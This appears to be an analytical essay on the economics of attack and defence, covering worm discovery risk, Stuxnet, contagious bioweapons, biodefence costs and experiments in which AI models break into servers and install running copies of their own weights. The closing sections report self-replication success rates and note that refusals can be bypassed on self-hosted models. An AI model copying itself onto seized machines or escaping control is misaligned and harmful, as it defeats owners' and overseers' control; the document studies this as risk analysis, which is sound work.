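If an attacker has to stay hidden, each infection raises the risk that the whole attack will fail, because it takes only one victim to find the worm and send a copy to a security company. Software makers can then release fixes to everybody for the flaws it uses, much as one sequenced sample can reveal what is causing an outbreak.

Let V be what the attacker loses on discovery, such as the value of future spying with the same exploit, and let p be the chance that any one host gives the attack away. Host n + 1 can cause this loss only if none of the first n has already done so, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The expected loss from taking host n + 1 is therefore

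p(1 − p)^n · V

and the expected loss from the first n hosts together is

V · [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The table uses V = $1 million and p = 1 in 10,000, both invented.

| Hosts already infected (n) | Chance that the attack is still secret | Expected loss from the next host | Total expected loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $100 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 90% | $90 | $95,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | $37 | $632,000 |
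| 50,000 | 0.7% | $0.67 | $993,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | less than one cent | $999,955 |

The first host costs $100 even if the attacker spends no money on it. After 10,000 hosts the next one costs about $37, and after 100,000 it costs almost nothing, because the secret is nearly certain to be out by then. The total cost can't exceed V. Discovery behaves like a marginal cost of pV per host below about 1/p hosts, and like a fixed cost of V far above that number.

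This gives attackers a reason to infect either very few hosts or very many. Suppose each host brings in $10 and enough owners are slow to patch that the worm can keep spreading after it is discovered. The attacker loses an average of $90 on each of the first hosts. The expected total loss grows to $670,000 at about 23,000 hosts, then shrinks until the attacker breaks even at about 100,000. This attacker should either infect nobody or plan for far more than 100,000 hosts. A spy who needs only a few hosts, each worth thousands of dollars, should infect only those.

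V can also be zero. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya used a leaked exploit, so they had no secret exploit to protect, though they might still have feared identification. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* says that investigators often trace attacks through human habits, such as reusing malware or building exploits in a particular way. A copy on a victim's machine may preserve such clues. For a criminal who could go to prison, V may be much larger than the price of an exploit.

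Discovery lowers the cost ratio but doesn't stop it from growing. In the earlier example, an attacker spent $1 million and the ratio reached 50 at a million hosts. If discovery also cost the attacker $1 million in future spying, the ratio would halve to 25, but it would still reach 2,500 at 100 million hosts. By contrast, a collection cost of $10 per host would keep the ratio below 5 however far the worm spread.

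The formula assumes that every host has the same chance of revealing the attack, independently of the others. But many machines run the same security software, which tends either to catch the worm on all of them or to miss it on all of them. This makes spreading cheaper than the formula suggests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that p is 2 in 10,000 and a 50% chance that the worm is invisible, so that p is zero. The first host still costs $100 on average, but the total expected loss after 10,000 hosts is $432,000, compared with $632,000 if p were known to be 1 in 10,000, and it can never exceed $500,000. An attacker who has reached 10,000 hosts without discovery also has good reason to think that the worm is invisible, so the next host costs only about $24 on average instead of $100.

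The probability p may also rise as the worm spreads, because a company may dismiss one strange crash as a fault but will investigate ten. Some hosts are also much riskier to attack than others. A worm that tries random addresses, as Slammer did, soon sends packets to networks that researchers monitor, whereas one that moves between neighboring machines may avoid them. These effects don't change the limit on the total loss, because an attacker can lose the same secret only once.

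### Stuxnet and the price of spreading

The makers of Stuxnet seem to have treated extra hosts as a drawback at first. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the oldest known version, which was circulating by November 2007. It spread only by infecting project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers used to program industrial controllers. It exploited no flaws in Windows, and its makers had programmed it to stop spreading on July 4, 2009.

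Somebody sent a copy of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, says no antivirus company understood what it was. To discover an attack, a defender therefore has to recognize it as well as encounter it, and recognition may be less likely when few other people have seen anything similar.

Later versions of Stuxnet spread much more aggressively. Symantec found that they used four Windows flaws that had no patch, and moved through local networks as well as on removable drives. But a copy still deleted itself from a USB drive after infecting three machines. The attackers would have had little reason to include this limit if infecting more machines had no drawback for them. They may also have wanted to spare bystanders for legal or diplomatic reasons, which would be another drawback that grew with the number of infections.

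The limit didn't contain Stuxnet. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to ten initial ones in five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. By late September 2010 it had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 60% of them in Iran. That figure includes only machines that could contact the attackers' servers.

One malfunctioning computer led to defenses against every copy of Stuxnet. A small security company in Belarus reported the worm on June 17, 2010. It had been looking into a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting (Zetter, 2011). By July 22, the issuer had revoked both of the stolen digital certificates that made the worm's files look legitimate. On August 2, Microsoft patched the flaw that the worm exploited on removable drives, and on September 14 it patched another in Windows' printing software.

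Nobody knows how many machines Stuxnet had infected when that customer asked for help. If the number was between 10,000 and 100,000, the natural estimate of p is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A single discovery is very weak evidence, so the true value could easily lie outside that range.

The quiet version went unrecognized for years, while the aggressive ones were discovered about 12 months after their earliest known sample. The formula predicts this, although the versions also differed in other ways. It is less clear why the attackers accepted the greater risk. McDonald and colleagues take the change as a sign that the early version hadn't fully achieved its goal, which would mean that reaching more machines had become worth more to the attackers. Langner speculates that the attackers had largely stopped worrying about detection because they had come to see the operation as an experiment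 with a new kind of weapon, which would mean that V had fallen. Symantec adds that the attackers had probably completed their initial attack by the time of the discovery, in which case secrecy was worth less to them than in 2007.

### How long secret exploits last

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) provide evidence from more than one attack, using records of the programs downloaded by 11 million computers with Symantec's security software. They started with flaws that were already public, identified malicious files that exploited each one, and looked for the earliest download of those files. If it came before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

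The study found 18 flaws that attackers had used before they became public between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had used a flaw for an average of 312 days before it became public, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. Attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study, while attacks using the other three reached thousands or millions.

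This split looks much like the choice between a quiet attack and a loud one. Bilge and Dumitras also suggest that criminals may keep a flaw from being discovered by holding back their exploit until they find a suitable target. But the numbers don't prove that fear of discovery kept the quiet attacks small. Many of the attackers may have wanted only a few victims and would have stopped early even if discovery would not have hurt them.

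The large attacks are harder to reconcile with the invented value of p. Bilge and Dumitras report that the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected. If p had been 1 in 10,000 and independent for each host, the chance of the worm escaping detection would have been less than one in a thousand trillion. An even chance would require p to be about 1 in 530,000. With V at $1 million, the first host would then cost about $2 instead of $100. The flaw that lasted 30 months was also one of the four that Stuxnet used, and other malware had exploited it for more than two years before it became public. Some attackers can therefore spread widely for a long time at little risk, perhaps because most victims rely on similar software that misses the same attacks.

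The sample leaves out flaws that are still secret, so the true average could be longer than 312 days. The method also missed about eight known zero-day flaws a year, including some that attackers exploited through web pages or documents. The 11 million computers were a small part of the world's total, so the real number of hosts was probably much higher in each case.

Bilge and Dumitras found that the volume of attacks through a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after it became public. Of the flaws disclosed in those four years that attackers went on to exploit, 42% were in use within 30 days of disclosure. The original attacker had lost V, but others could now copy the exploit without paying to develop it. These later attackers did not risk exposing a secret with each new victim, because the flaw was already public.

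## Contagious pathogens as weapons

A worm's author who wants money has to collect it from the victims, but someone who releases a disease to kill people has nothing to collect. If the disease is contagious, most victims catch it from one another. The argument that copying favors attackers depends on this contagion when it is applied to biological weapons, but many of the best-known numbers about these weapons come from biological agents that do not spread between people.

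### Contagious and non-contagious agents

An attacker using an agent that doesn't pass from person to person, such as anthrax, has to expose every victim directly. In a 1969 report, United Nations experts called the result of such an attack "a once-for-all disaster". One release might expose many people, so the average cost per victim could be low, but exposing a second city takes a second release.

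Releasing a pathogen that rarely or never spreads between people can still do great damage. *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997) models the release of three such agents in a suburb of a major city. It estimates losses of $477.7 million to $26.2 billion per 100,000 people exposed, or about $4,800 to $262,000 per person. Giving preventive treatment quickly reduced losses more than anything else in the model. Because these agents spread so little, few people beyond those exposed in the release need treatment, but defenders still have to identify them.

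A broadcast attack can also lead to very large defense spending. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organizations, and five people died. *Biosurveillance* (2012) cites a government figure of almost $32 billion for American spending on biodefense and disease monitoring between 2001 and 2007. Thirteen years after the attacks, the federal biodefense budget was nearly 11 times as large as before them, according to *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* (2023). Most of this money was meant to protect against possible future attacks, so it is not the cost of defending against the letters.

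Each person infected with a contagious agent infects R others on average. If R is 2 and the attacker infects ten people, the tenth round of transmission alone produces 10,240 new cases, but the attacker has paid only for the first ten infections. The marginal cost c is about as close to zero as it was for Slammer.

Contagion also gives defenders an opportunity that they lack against worms. An infected computer goes on attacking others until somebody cleans it or switches it off, so partial patching only slows a worm. Most people with an infection such as influenza stop being contagious within days or weeks. If each of them infects fewer than one other person in that time, the outbreak dies out, after a total of about s/(1 − R) cases from s initial ones. When a share v of the population is immune, R falls to R₀(1 − v), where R₀ is its value with no immunity. Defenders therefore need

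v > 1 − 1/R₀

The table shows an outbreak that starts with ten people and has an R₀ of 3. It assumes that people mix at random and that immunity is complete.

| Share of people immune | R | Expected total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | Keeps growing until few people are left to infect |
| 50% | 1.5 | Keeps growing, but more slowly |
| 70% | 0.9 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 14 |

Premise 3 is therefore too strong here. Defenders have to pay d for somewhat more than two thirds of the population, and the rest are protected because their neighbors are. For a disease as contagious as measles, with an R₀ of about 15, the share rises to 93%, so defenders avoid paying d for only about 7% of people.

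Two smallpox outbreaks show how much defenders may spend on people who never meet an infected person. In New York in 1947, one patient started an outbreak in which 12 people became ill and two died. According to the United Nations experts, the city revaccinated more than five million people within a month, or over 400,000 for each case. In Moscow in 1960, one patient led to 46 cases and three deaths. There, 5,500 teams vaccinated 6.4 million people in a week, while health workers kept 9,000 people under medical supervision. The defenders stopped both outbreaks, although their results were terrible by the cost ratio. They could stop them because a vaccine already existed, so they had only d left to pay.

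In the influenza pandemic of 1957, by contrast, the experts estimate that 2.5 million of Czechoslovakia's 14 million people fell ill. About half of the sick had jobs, and they missed an average of six days of work, or about 7.5 million working days in total. Only about one patient in 5,000 died.

### The 1969 cost comparison

Writers on biological weapons often repeat one set of cost figures. Watchtower, a publisher for the Jehovah's Witnesses, puts the cost of killing the unprotected civilians in a square kilometer at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and about $1 with biological weapons (given as $2.50 per square mile). It credits the figures only to "one analysis", but other writers commonly attribute them to experts who advised the United Nations in 1969.

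The table of costs in the experts' own report estimates the area that one bomber could affect with each type of weapon and, separately, what a country would have to invest over several years to build a substantial capability of its own. Neither the table nor the chapter on economics gives a cost per square kilometer. *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, an N.Z. Press Association newspaper report from that July, also gives the investment figures but no cost per area.

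| Weapon | Area affected by one bomber | Investment in the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Up to 300 km² | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| Chemical (nerve agent) | Up to 60 km² | $1 billion to $5 billion |
| Biological | Up to 100,000 km² | $1 billion to $5 billion |

Dividing the investment by the area gives $10,000 to $50,000 per square kilometer for biological weapons and at least $17 million for the other two. These figures overstate the cost of a single attack, because a program that costs billions can produce more than one weapon. But they show that a figure of $1 can't include much of F. At best, it is an estimate of what attacking one more square kilometer costs a country that already has the weapons, aircraft and trained crews.

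Neither set of numbers is evidence about contagion, because both would be the same if infected people never infected anyone else. The 100,000 square kilometers is the area that the bomber's load might reach directly. The experts list a possible epidemic separately, under "other effects", and warn that the area with an effective dose might be much smaller. The comparison therefore suggests that biological agents are cheap to disperse over a large, unprotected population.

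The experts wrote that chemical and biological weapons "are not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon", because a country could not rely on them alone and would have to pay for them on top of its ordinary forces.

### What past programs spent

The experts' range of $1 billion to $5 billion, or roughly $9 billion to $45 billion in 2026 dollars, is one estimate of F for a government. The Soviet Union may well have spent more. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, report that the Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, lasted more than six decades and probably developed effective munitions.

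They call this program an anomaly. About two dozen countries have run organized biological weapons programs since 1900. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means for large-scale attacks.

However, these programs are an uncertain guide to what the cheapest contagious attack would cost. Governments wanted weapons they could store, aim and use in a war, and they spent much of the money on meeting those requirements. The United Nations experts point out that a squadron of modern bombers costs far more than the bombs it carries. Contagion would replace part of that delivery system, so the historical figures may overstate F for an attacker who doesn't care where the disease goes.

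Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the best-known private group that tried to use biological weapons. It had trained scientists, its own laboratories and assets that outsiders estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, though how much it spent on biological weapons is much less certain. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people in and around Tokyo with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have died. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult then used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people.

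Aum's failure is good evidence that money and motivation are not enough, but Aum is only one group, and neither of these agents is contagious. Members also traveled to Zaire in 1992, apparently to look for the Ebola virus, but there is no sign that they obtained it.

F includes the cost of failures like these, just as it includes the wages of people who search for software flaws and find none. If an attempt costs $10 million and one in 20 succeeds, the expected spending per success is $200 million. An attacker who can afford only one attempt has a 95% chance of getting nothing.

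F may also be falling. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the biologist Kevin Esvelt predicted that within a decade, tens of thousands of people would be able to kill millions single-handedly if existing trends continued. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet credibly identified a virus that could cause a new pandemic, so his forecast depended on discoveries that scientists had not made. He wants governments to stop funding the search for such viruses and to require companies that make DNA to screen every order for dangerous sequences. Screening is a shared defense that raises F. Esvelt expects it to stop individuals who depend on commercial suppliers, but not states or other well-funded groups.

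### Does AI lower the fixed cost?

PauseAI mentions students who got a chatbot to list the steps toward a new pandemic. Such a list would save an attacker some reading, but Aum's scientists had access to books and still failed. AI's effect on F depends much more on whether it helps people do the practical work.

Written tests suggest that it could. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These precautions don't establish that the models would have helped.

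In 2024 Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, had teams plan hypothetical attacks with or without an AI model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Cross and Carus, who cite this study among the skeptical ones, wrote in October 2025 that the effect of AI on the threat was "untested and unproven", particularly for people with little or moderate skill. They noted that the public evidence came from expert panels, workshops, exercises and questions put to chatbots, and that nobody was known to have tried the advice in practice.

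In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of practical biology tasks, and it published the results in 2026. Some participants could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

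This study is the most relevant because it measured what people did in a laboratory. It is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn a novice into a competent virologist. But the two completion rates represent only about four and five people, so the trial couldn't have ruled out even a doubling of the rate. It also tested only novices, and the models available in December 2026 are far stronger. The studies therefore leave open whether today's models lower F, and by how much. They better support the narrower conclusion that scores on written tests overstated how much the 2025 models helped beginners in a laboratory.

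Cross and Carus quote University of Cambridge researchers who expect the physical work to remain a bottleneck because designs still need repeated real-world testing. If the researchers are right, AI will lower F mainly for people who already have laboratories and experience. These people are fewer than novices but have much less left to learn.

### When more victims are worth less than nothing

A contagious disease may spread back to the country that released it, whereas a worm's author can keep the worm off his own computers. The United Nations experts warned that such a disease would endanger the attacker as much as the target, whatever protective measures the attacker had taken.

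This can turn premise 4 upside down. Suppose an attacker gains b from each victim on the enemy's side and loses h from each victim on its own. If a share s of all victims is on its own side, the average victim is worth

(1 − s)·b − s·h

to the attacker. If h is ten times b, this is negative once more than one victim in 11 is on the attacker's own side. At the start of an outbreak, s may be close to zero. It rises as the disease spreads, and the attacker can't call a halt when the gains run out. Stuxnet's makers could at least program a limit into each copy, and even that didn't contain the worm.

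A government could try to keep s low by protecting its own population first. It would then have to pay for defense as well as attack, and a mass vaccination campaign against a disease that nobody has would be hard to explain.

Cross and Carus argue that states have mostly avoided biological weapons because the weapons are of little use, and only secondarily because treaties forbid them. Their main evidence is how rarely anyone has used them. The only large-scale use was Japan's against China in the Second World War, and smaller attacks achieved little or nothing. France, Britain and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones. Cross and Carus think COVID-19 has made deliberately releasing a contagious pathogen even less attractive, because governments have seen how unpredictably one spreads. They expect states to be more interested in assassination and sabotage,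 because nobody can prove who did it. Such attacks have few intended victims, so contagion would be a disadvantage.

Koblentz (2009) notes in *Living Weapons* that biological weapons can't deter an enemy as nuclear weapons do, although people call them "the poor man's atomic bomb." To deter anyone, a government would have to announce that it had biological weapons, and nearly every country has promised not to have them.

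Davis (1999) disputes part of this history in *Nuclear blindness*. He says President Nixon's declaration ending the American program in 1969 gave the impression that the weapons were uncontrollable and that the program had failed to make usable ones, "when in fact the opposite was true". Western governments then stopped looking for such programs elsewhere and overlooked the Soviet one. If Davis is right, states had better reasons to want these weapons than Cross and Carus allow. But a usable weapon isn't necessarily contagious, so his objection does less to weaken the point that contagious diseases can spread back to the attacker.

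Cross and Carus also count fewer state programs today than in the late 1970s, when there were ten. Their count depends on intelligence services, which they say grossly underestimated the Soviet program near the end of the Cold War. The lack of known attacks is stronger evidence than the lack of known programs, because a large epidemic is much harder to hide than a laboratory.

Motives can also change. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, find no evidence that any state program directly tried to develop weapons that could threaten humanity's survival. They add that a breakdown of the treaty banning biological weapons, or a war between great powers, could create reasons to do so. A government that expects to be destroyed anyway may give little weight to h in the formula.

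CSBA's *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007) says that many terrorist groups, perhaps including most of the largest and most capable, may not want to cause mass casualties with any weapon. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists the belief that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks among the "myths" of the field. The CSBA report considers a highly virulent, engineered contagious agent the most dangerous biological weapon and probably the least likely in the near term. It still advises governments to plan on the assumption that some group will eventually be both able and willing to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack.

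None of this deters an attacker who wants indiscriminate harm. For someone who hopes to end civilization, h is zero or even counts as a gain, so every further victim serves their aim and premise 4 holds in full. Esvelt writes that such people can be deterred only by convincing them that every method open to them will fail. Cross and Carus accept that apocalyptic groups are the exception, but add that exhaustive efforts to find any today have failed. That is less reassuring about individuals than about organized groups, because individuals don't need to recruit anyone or publish their beliefs. A high F currently excludes nearly all of them, so even a modest fall in F could matter more here than for states.

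### What defenders pay

Vaccines against COVID-19 give a fairly clear division between G and d. The US government promised the company Moderna up to $955 million in 2020 to develop its vaccine, and agreed to pay about $15 per dose for the first 100 million doses. From March 2021, Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid about $40 for giving each dose. Two doses therefore cost about $110 per person. Above roughly nine million people, this comes to more than the development money, and for all 340 million Americans it would be about $38 billion. (The $955 million leaves out decades of earlier research and the vaccines that failed, so the true G was larger.)

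That vaccination campaign would give a cost ratio of about 4 if an attacker had spent $10 billion to cause the pandemic, and nearly 4,000 if the attacker had spent $10 million. The campaign is equally worthwhile in both cases, but many more people could afford the cheaper attack.

Delay is a worse problem for vaccines than price. Esvelt notes that scientists can design one within 24 hours of reading a pathogen's genetic sequence, but testing, manufacturing and distribution take much longer. Governments have set a goal of 100 days. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced, so a vaccine that met the goal would have come too late for those people.

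Earlier detection gives defenders some of that time. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and other points of entry, and looking for any sequence whose abundance grows exponentially. Covering all 328 American ports of entry would probably cost less than $1 billion a year, or under $3 per resident. He thinks a basic global network that monitored air travel could cost as little as tens of millions of dollars. If cases double every four days, defenders who detect an outbreak 20 days earlier face one thirty-second as many infections.

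The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what to look for, so one network could cover many threats, including a virus that spreads for years before it causes symptoms. Older systems are more limited. BioWatch samples the air in American cities for certain known agents. *Biosurveillance* puts its cost at about $13.7 million in 2005 and calls it economically unfeasible to put such sensors everywhere. Esvelt's figures are estimates for a network that did not yet exist, and people would still have to act on its warnings for it to protect anyone.

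Protective equipment lets defenders act before there is a vaccine. Esvelt wants governments to stockpile respirators for the workers who maintain food, water, power, health care and policing, about one seventh of the population. He puts the cost at less than $300 per person. If that means per worker, equipping 49 million Americans would cost less than $15 billion. Respirators are already on sale, but as of 2022 no one had developed the kind he wants, which would be comfortable all day and protect even untrained wearers.

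| Defense | Estimated cost | Who pays | Use against an unknown pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | About $1 billion to develop, then $110 per person | Shared, then per person | None until scientists develop a new one |
| Sequencing at US ports of entry | Under $1 billion a year | Shared | Gives warning if the pathogen is spreading |
| Protective equipment | Under $300 per essential worker | Per person | Works against airborne diseases if people wear it |
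| Germicidal lamps | $10,000 to $20,000 per 100 m² a year | Per building | Likely to kill most airborne pathogens |

General defenses save mostly on d. Vaccinating all Americans against three new pathogens would cost about $115 billion, nearly all of it for doses and delivery. A stockpile of reusable respirators could serve in all three outbreaks for $15 billion once, plus upkeep. This comparison makes the respirators look better than they are, since they would protect one person in seven and do little to stop the disease among everyone else. They would keep society working until the vaccine was ready.

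Cleaning the air protects people without their having to do anything. Esvelt's preferred method is ultraviolet light at wavelengths that kill microbes but hardly penetrate human skin or eyes. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a later version of these proposals, still includes germicidal light and ventilation alongside protective equipment. By 2022 the light had worked well against pathogens in laboratories, but nobody had measured how much it reduced transmission between people, and regulators wanted more safety studies before allowing higher doses.

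Clean air in a building benefits the owner every winter, unlike a patch on a camera. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker, and hopes that employers will install the lamps to avoid these losses. Employers probably wouldn't at 2022 prices, because in an office with ten square meters per worker, the lamps would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker each year. They would have to prevent at least half of the losses to break even, and people catch many of their infections at home. Esvelt expects light-emitting diodes to be much cheaper eventually, but says their efficiency would first have to improve at least 50-fold.

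## AI agents that run on the machines they seize

An AI worm uses a model to work out its own way into each new host, such as through an old unpatched flaw or a password that nobody changed, so its author doesn't have to buy an exploit or wait for one to leak. But each attempt needs inference, which means running the trained model to produce output, and this takes far more computing power than sending one of Slammer's packets. Unlike a virus, which can reproduce in the cells of almost everyone who catches it, an AI worm can't run its model on most of the computers it infects.

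Most large AI models run on GPUs, processors that engineers originally designed for graphics. If one attempt takes h hours on a GPU and succeeds with probability s, and the attacker pays w per GPU-hour, then inference adds

c = w·h/s

to the cost of each new host. A worm that runs on seized computing, meaning computing power taken from victims' machines or accounts, brings w down to zero. It doesn't change h or s, so the worm still has to find h/s hours of GPU time for every host it adds.

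### Fifteen runs on a test network

Guan and colleagues gave their worm an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download and run. It fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The team's own software guides the model through one stage of the attack at a time and records what the model has tried. A copy of the worm on a machine without a suitable GPU sends its requests to a copy on a machine that has one.

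They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. Nobody directed the worm during a run. On average it identified the planted weakness on 31.3 hosts, took full control of 23.1 and started working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. (Guan and colleagues also write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that is 23.1 as a share of 31.3. As a share of 33, it is 70%.)

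Only 44% of individual attempts to take control succeeded. In about two thirds of the failures, the model identified the weakness and chose a suitable method but then wrote faulty code. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, multiplies the success rates of the three stages to estimate that an attempt has about a 37% chance of completing all of them. The worm did far better than that over a week because different copies kept returning to the same machines.

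Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Using public information about these flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. This strengthens premise 3. Patching one flaw can stop a worm that carries one fixed exploit, but it closes only one of several routes for an AI worm. The defense cost per host, d, then has to cover weak passwords and careless settings as well as patches.

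The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran security software. The 62% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a real company, where many machines may have no weakness the model can use and somebody may notice the failed attempts. On the other hand, the team deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm, and it used a fairly small model that is no longer new.

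### Does another host cost nothing?

In the main runs, all of the worm's inference ran on 30 GPUs that the laboratory housed and paid for. The 15 runs shared these GPUs, so each worm had the equivalent of two throughout. Taking over a GPU host did not give a worm more computing power.

Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a captured GPU host. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They gave it administrator access in advance, so this rate covers only installation, not the break-in. The worm started a copy that relied on another machine's model in 30 of the 32. These tests show the parts of a self-sustaining worm, but no worm in them grew by using computing power it had captured itself.

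The laboratory's figures give a rough value for h/s. Two GPUs supply 336 GPU-hours in seven days, and the worm added 20.4 hosts in that time, so each host took at most about 16.5 GPU-hours. Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who describes $250,000 a year as 15 times the current price of an H100, a common data-center GPU. That price is about $1.90 an hour, or at most about $31 per new host.

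An attacker who has seized the GPUs doesn't pay the $31, but c also includes the income the attacker gives up by using them to attack a host instead of selling their time. If stolen GPU time sold at the full market price, c would be $31, and the cost ratio in the earlier example, where each owner spends $50, would level off at about 1.6. Stolen goods usually sell for less, and at a tenth of the market price the ratio would level off at about 16. For an attacker who has no buyer, or doesn't want one, c is close to zero. Guan and colleagues are therefore right about the cash cost of a worm that runs on captured GPUs, but c can be higher than zero.

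### How many infections must each GPU support?

A worm that relies on captured computing has to gain GPUs as it gains copies, or the copies will wait longer and longer for inference. The calculation below is an illustration based on Guan and colleagues' figures, not one of their results. Let g be the share of newly infected hosts that can run the model, q the chance of setting it up successfully, and m the number of new infections that each working GPU host supports before its owner cleans it. Each GPU host then leads to g·q·m others, and the supply of computing sustains itself only if

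m > 1/(g·q)

This is like the R = 1 threshold for a contagious disease. On the test network, 5 of the 33 hosts could run the model and 68.8% of installations worked, so each working GPU host would have to support about ten further infections to sustain the spread. At 16.5 GPU-hours per infection, that takes about a week. The table assumes one GPU per host.

| Share of hosts that can run the model | Infections each GPU host must support | Time needed at 16.5 GPU-hours each | Time needed with inference ten times as fast |
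|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (5 of 33) | 9.6 | 6.6 days | 16 hours |
| 5% | 29 | 20 days | 2 days |
| 1% | 145 | 100 days | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 1,455 | 2.7 years | 100 days |

Most real networks probably belong in the lower rows. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory for the model. Even if each GPU sat in a separate computer, there would be at most one for every 20 of the roughly 400 million machines that were vulnerable to WannaCry. Owners also have good reason to watch these machines closely, because a recent data-center GPU costs $25,000 to $40,000 and a model that takes up much of its memory may keep the owner's programs from running.

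Other facts favor the attacker. A worm could look for GPU hosts first instead of attacking machines in the order it finds them, and an organization that owns one such GPU often owns many. Defenders also have to remove every copy of the worm. In one run, the researchers had accidentally left management passwords for the test network in the worm's files, and the worm used them to spread very quickly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which used the same passwords to spread through the network again. They excluded this run from their results.

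### Models that copy their own weights

In earlier experiments on self-replication, the models had direct access to the target and did not have to break in. Researchers at Fudan University asked two open-weight models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, to make running copies of themselves on a separate file system. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary, reports that the models succeeded in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. It also points to statistical gaps in the research. Air and colleagues cite a later Fudan experiment in which a model with 32 billion parameters had a 70% success rate.

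In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills that replication requires, such as obtaining resources and copying weights. They found that the five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat, but passed many of the tests and were improving rapidly.

Air and colleagues then combined the break-in with the copying. A model had to enter a server through a simple flaw planted for the test, install a model and its software there, and get the new copy to answer requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

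| Model | Weights it installed | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
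| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Air and colleagues treat the commercial models' results as a guide to what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Refusals are unlikely to stop attackers for long. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, but Guan and colleagues point out that attackers who run a model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards.

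Qwen3.5-122B was much better at breaking in than at copying itself. It gained full control of the server in 64% of runs but found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. Guan and colleagues' worm also had more trouble setting up its model than starting an ordinary copy, so the model seems to be the hardest part of an AI worm to reproduce.

The model's weights are by far the largest part of the worm. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, more than 100 million times the size of a Slammer packet. Sending it at 100 megabits per second takes over an hour, during which a defender may notice the traffic. In some runs, the attacking model instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The infected machine then doesn't have to send them, but the worm depends on a site that could block the download.

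In one test, researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a working copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland took over one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, without human help.

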